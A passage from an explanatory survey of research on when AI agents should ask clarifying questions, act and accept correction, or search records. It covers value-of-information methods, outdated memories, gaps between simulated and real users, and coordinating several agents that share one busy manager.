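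The first result follows almost directly from the definition of an ambiguous task. It doesn't show that questions are better than corrections, because an agent that learns from corrections will find fewer of its later tasks ambiguous. The second result assumes that answers are truthful and that each question divides the possibilities evenly.

An agent needs corrections because users' preferences change. Suppose there are two options and the user's preference switches once, at a random time, with no sign of the switch in the requests. An agent that ignores corrections gets at least about a quarter of its tasks wrong on average, while one that updates its notes after the first error makes only one mistake.

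### When a note goes out of date

Liang and colleagues tested four agents on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. In the shop, the agent had to pick the one product whose features were all acceptable to the user, or buy nothing. The agents first learned each user's preferences, and the researchers then tested them on new requests without feedback. The simulated users then changed their preferences, and the agents went through another round of learning and testing. The table gives the percentage of test tasks the agents got right.

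| Agent | Household, first test | Household, after the change | Shopping, first test | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3 | 44.8 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Questions only | 54.1 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 56.0 |
| Corrections only | 67.9 | 68.3 | 38.9 | 66.9 |
| Both | 70.5 | 68.8 | 41.3 | 70.3 |

After the change, the questions-only agent did worse at household tasks than the agent with no memory. Its incorrect notes removed the ambiguity that would have made it ask. The sorting robot would fail the same way after a mistaken approval.

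Adding questions to corrections improved results by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points in these tests. Questions helped more during learning, when an agent that could ask avoided many early mistakes. Whether this is worth the user's time depends on how much a question burdens the user compared with a mistake and its correction, and the experiment did not quantify either burden.

Newer models may not reliably detect outdated notes either. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 situations in which later information made a memory invalid, and the best model answered 55.2% of the test questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption if the user's question contained it. They also had difficulty detecting when a change in one part of a person's life made related memories doubtful.

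One remedy is to store whether each preference still holds. *HabitusMem* (2026) keeps a withdrawn preference in memory and marks it as retracted. The agent can then recognise an option that relies on the old preference, even if the option is worded differently, which it couldn't do if it had deleted the record. The agent still has to learn of the change first, either because someone mentions it or because it asks.

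### Simulating the answer before asking

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replace the instruction to ask when unsure with a calculation, using the value of information that also guided the agents that pay to see a reward. The language model makes all the estimates:

1. It gives a probability for each thing the user might want.
2. It writes a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers.
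3. It predicts how likely each answer is.
4. For each answer, it revises its probabilities and works out how good the best action would then be.

The net value of a question q is

Net value(q) = Σ Pr(y) × V(after y) − V(now) − c

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, V is the expected result of the best action, and c is the query cost. The agent keeps asking the question with the highest net value until none is positive, and then acts.

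Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that a traveller wants the cheapest flight and a 30% chance that they want the fastest. The right choice is worth 1 point and the wrong one is worth 0. Choosing the cheapest flight without asking is worth 0.7 points on average. A question that reveals which flight the traveller wants raises this to 1, before subtracting the question's cost, c, so the agent asks when c is below 0.3.

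A rule based only on confidence can't account for how serious a mistake would be. In one example from the paper, an agent had to identify an animal for 1 point or diagnose a patient for 10, with 0.05 deducted per question. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions. The value-of-information agent kept asking and reached the right diagnosis, constipation, after 13. In the animal task, it stopped after eight questions and correctly guessed an alpaca at 55% confidence, while the confidence-based agent continued to the 17th question.

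The table gives GPT-4.1's results with 100 possible animals and 15 possible diseases. The scores match the total for ten animal games and one diagnosis, minus the penalty for the questions.

| When the agent stopped asking | Questions per animal | Score, c = 0.01 | Score, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| before the first question | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| when it judged itself ready | 17.8 | 10.26 | 2.89 |
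| at 90% confidence | 8.5 | 11.49 | 7.84 |
| after 10 questions | 10 | 12.70 | 8.30 |
| after 20 questions (10 for a patient) | 20 | 14.40 | 6.00 |
| when no question was worth its cost | 11.5 to 11.8 | 14.14 | 9.07 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the difference between scores of 14.14 and 11.49 at the lower question cost, but asking a fixed 20 questions scored 14.40. That strategy did badly at the higher cost, whereas the value-of-information agent did well at both. However, the agent asked almost as many questions per animal at the higher cost (11.5) as at the lower one (11.8).

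A test on the same game with Gemini 2.5 Flash covered more costs per question. The other methods had an advantage because the researchers picked the best setting for each of them at each cost.

| Query cost | Best tuned alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the agent would have done better by never asking. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers, since looking only one question ahead normally makes an agent ask too little. Its probabilities were less accurate for diseases than for animals. Choosing the highest of several rough estimates also tends to favour one that is too high.

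The results were mixed on the other tasks too. When GPT-4.1 recommended flights at a cost of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 0.35 and asked 1.5 questions on average, while an agent that asked the best fixed number of questions scored 0.32. In an online shop at a cost of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 0.52, while an agent that never asked scored 0.54.

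The method needs no confidence threshold, but the designer still has to set the query cost and the value of a good result. It also assigns the same cost to every question, although a fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

### Answers that help later, and answers that come too late

Dong and colleagues count only a question's benefit to the current task, which can make an agent that remembers answers ask too little. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a seat preference that costs 0.15 to ask about and improves each flight booking by 0.05. No single booking justifies the question, so an agent that considers one task at a time never asks. The total benefit first exceeds the cost at the fourth booking, when it reaches 0.20. The benefit of a label similarly adds up when the agent often revisits the labelled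 state.

The agent estimates how often each kind of task will come up and how much an answer would improve it, then subtracts the effort of answering and a penalty for disclosing personal information. In a test with simulated users, each with 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers would also help with later tasks. An agent that counted only the benefit to the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while the new agent learned 80.3%. Asking about everything was worse than asking nothing. The calculation assumes that the preference lasts. If the traveller changes their mind after two flights, the answer will not have helped enough to justify the question.

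Answers can also lose value while the agent works. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by supplying missing information at different points in long tasks. Information about the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about an input still helped until about halfway. After the midpoint, clarification of any kind led to worse results than never asking. An agent with a question about the goal should therefore ask before starting, even if it could work for a while without the answer.

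### Acting first and letting the person correct it

An agent may not need to ask at all if its mistakes are cheap to correct. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this possibility in a method called REVOIR. It compares two values:

Value of asking = expected result after the answer − cost of the question and answer

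Value of acting = expected result now + Pr(correction) × (expected result after the correction − cost of the correction)

If the person can't correct the action, the second part of the value of acting disappears. REVOIR takes the probability of a correction to be 1 minus the probability of the most likely interpretation. It asks only if asking has a higher value than acting.

In the flight example, suppose the agent only suggests a flight at first, a question costs 0.1, and a correction costs 0.2. Asking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and suggesting the cheapest flight is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.94, so the agent should suggest it without asking. Asking always adds the cost of a question, while suggesting adds the cost of a correction only 30% of the time, so asking is better only if a correction costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a question. If the agent instead buys a ticket that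 can't be refunded, a wrong choice can't be corrected. Buying without asking is then worth only 0.7, so the agent should ask.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. REVOIR and the information-gain method did not penalize messages up to 300 words from the agent and 150 from the user.

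| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompt the model to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Weigh information gain against cost | 8.2 | 0.529 | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.556 |
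| REVOIR | 5.2 | 0.550 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.569 |

When the user could correct it, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions, and the total of questions and corrections fell from 5.2 to 3.6. The total rose for the other methods that asked questions. REVOIR's total fell at six of the seven word limits tested, but rose from 1.9 to 2.2 at the tightest limit. Its answers were hardly better than those of the model that was only prompted (0.569 against 0.568), so its main advantage here was taking less of the user's time.

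The benefit was clearer in simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked. For these results, REVOIR was given examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it did about as well as the agent that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions.

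An agent can also answer every likely interpretation at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions of the film. When this model used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions. The grading didn't penalise length, which gave long answers an advantage. But reading a short list may well take a user less effort than answering a question, and neither formula above includes this option unless the model proposes it.

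### How far simulated replies can be trusted

In these methods, the agent simulates a user's reply to decide whether a question is worth asking, and the experiment then uses another simulated user to answer the questions it asks. If both simulated users are more helpful than real people, questions will look more valuable than they are, and the experiment won't reveal the error.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used different models and prompts for the two roles. They also tested a simulated user who answered 20% of clarification requests with replies such as "I don't remember exactly". Although the agent did not account for such replies, REVOIR still matched or beat the other methods in answer quality.

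They then asked nine people to judge whether the final answers in recorded conversations would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, or 81%, mostly on answers that the simulated user had accepted. Of the 18 answers it rejected, people would have rejected only eight. Real users may therefore correct an agent less often than the simulation suggests. Acting first would then be less work for them, but some mistakes would go uncorrected, because several of the answers people accepted didn't match what the user was supposed to have meant.

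*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found similar differences. It had 451 people take the customer's role in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. On an index of similarity to real users, the best simulation scored 76.0 out of 100, while groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users gave complete information too early, showed little real uncertainty and seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with people. More capable models did not reliably make the simulation more realistic.

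Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with tests with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, tests with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones.

The differences between methods in the tables above are often smaller than these errors. Testing every method in a table with the same simulated user makes the comparison fairer, but a user who always answers clearly favours methods that ask more. In the flight example, if a traveller gives a usable answer only two times in three, the question is worth 0.2 instead of 0.3. An agent could learn this rate from its own users' replies, but neither Dong and colleagues nor Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tried this.

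### Searching for the answer or asking a busy person

When one person supervises several agents, a question from one agent delays the answer to another. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) work out how agents should share that person's attention when each lacks one piece of information.

Suppose each agent is arranging a purchase and doesn't know the longest delivery time its manager will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer or do other work on the task, such as comparing prices. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while it waits. The manager is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question per period. If an agent finds the answer first, it withdraws its question. There are four costs: w for each period a task remains unfinished, c for each search, κ for sending a question, and η for the manager's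 time in answering it. (Here c is the price of a search, and κ and η together make up the query cost.)

Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

Suppose the records contain the answer with probability p = 0.8, and each search finds it with probability α = 0.5 if it is there. The first search then has a 0.40 chance of finding the answer. That chance falls to 0.33 after one failure, 0.25 after two and 0.17 after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't in the records.

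Suppose an agent has sent its question and has no other work. It should search while the manager is away only if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the manager's time and an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = w = 1 and a = 0.5, it saves 3 points, so the four searches above are worth 1.2, 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 points. If each search subtracts 0.6 points, the agent should give up after three failures.

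A separate threshold, which depends on κ, determines when the agent should send the question. In an example with p = 0.6, α = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if κ is 3, and after three if κ is 8. Once it has asked, κ no longer matters, and it should keep searching until five searches have failed.

### Why an agent with other work may ask earlier

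Wang, Liu and Wang show that an agent may do better to ask its question right away even when it has something else to do. The table gives the expected total cost of the two options for an agent with p = 0.5, α = 1, a = 0.5, c = 0.1, and the other three costs equal to 1.

| First move | No other work | One period of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search, then ask if that fails | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask at once, and search if the manager is away | 3.30 | 3.55 |

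The agent can't search and work in the same period, but it can work while the manager answers. Searching first therefore takes time from the agent's other work, if it has any. Asking first raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75, but lowers the total cost.

This also depends on the agent being able to withdraw a question. If it had to stop searching once it had asked, it would search first in both cases. So asking fewer questions is not always a sign of a better agent. The same effect is common when agents can search repeatedly. An extra period of work increased the best expected number of answers from the manager in at least 88% of the settings tested.

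### Why each agent can't rank its own question

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that when agents share one person, no priority score based only on an agent's own task is always best. Such scores offer the simplest way to share the person: each agent scores its question, and the person answers the highest first. In their example, the person answers one question every period, and a single search shows whether the records contain the answer. Task A loses 4 points per period of delay, and the records contain its answer with probability 0.75. Task B loses 1 point per period, and the probability is 0.10. Task C loses 0.5 points per period, and only the person knows its answer.

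| Waiting tasks | Total cost if A goes first | If B goes first | If C goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

If only agents A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, whose task is urgent. If C is waiting too, the person should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for C. If the person answered A first, B and C would probably both have to wait for the person.

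Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang, Liu and Wang calculate the cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks that share the person. The extra cost of sharing is that pair's "price" of attention. If neither task has any work left or any chance of finding its answer by searching, the price is the smaller delay cost divided by a. With delay costs of 4 and 1 and a = 0.5, the price is 2 points, because the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average.

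In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates a plan's total by adding the costs of the separate tasks and the prices of all the pairs, then chooses the plan with the lowest total. It finds the best plan if no more than two tasks still lack information. If only the person can supply the missing answers, the policy's cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

### How much coordination saves

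The researchers compared this policy with the best possible plan in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each. Of the four alternatives, one planned each task as if the person were available only for that task, and the other three followed simple rules.

| Policy | Average cost above the minimum | Worst case | Average saving from pairwise coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise coordination | 0.07% | 1.87% | – |
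| Plan each task separately | 1.24% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% | 18.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% | 28.7% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% | 30.6% |

Pairwise coordination cut costs by 18% to 31% compared with the three simple rules. Most of the saving came from weighing searches, work and questions properly within each task, since planning each task separately already brought costs close to the minimum. Coordination itself saved only 1.1% on average, but it matters more with many agents. In larger simulations, its saving over separate planning rose from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

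The policy needs estimates of p, α and a. In tests with wrong estimates, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the minimum, but the worst case was 10.3% above. When the estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, planning each task separately did slightly better than the policy.

They also ran the policies with real language-model agents that chose suppliers, four tasks at a time, while a script played the manager. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly. When the manager was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, coordination saved an average of 11.2% compared with separate planning. With coordination, the agents searched 3.6 times and asked 3.0 questions per group of tasks, whereas with separate planning they asked all four questions and did not search. The average saving was close to the 9.4% the model had predicted, although savings across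 the ten groups had a standard deviation of 27.2%. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, coordination made no difference.

### When the person's answer may be wrong

The model assumes that every answer from the manager and every successful search is correct, so one answer always settles a question. If answers could be wrong, an agent might have to ask again or check the records after hearing from the manager, and each extra question would delay the other agents. The best order would also depend on how reliable the manager is on each subject. A tired manager with many questions to answer might make more mistakes, which would be another reason to search first.

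The agents also never act on a guess. Wang, Liu and Wang suggest letting them do so, at the risk of having to redo the work, which would bring their model closer to REVOIR. An agent with a good guess and a task that is easy to undo could then leave the person free to help other agents.

The model also simplifies people's availability. Whether the person is free in one period doesn't affect whether they are free in the next, and they answer one question at a time. In practice, people often check in for a while and answer several questions together. When they do, agents would do better to have their questions ready before the person arrives.
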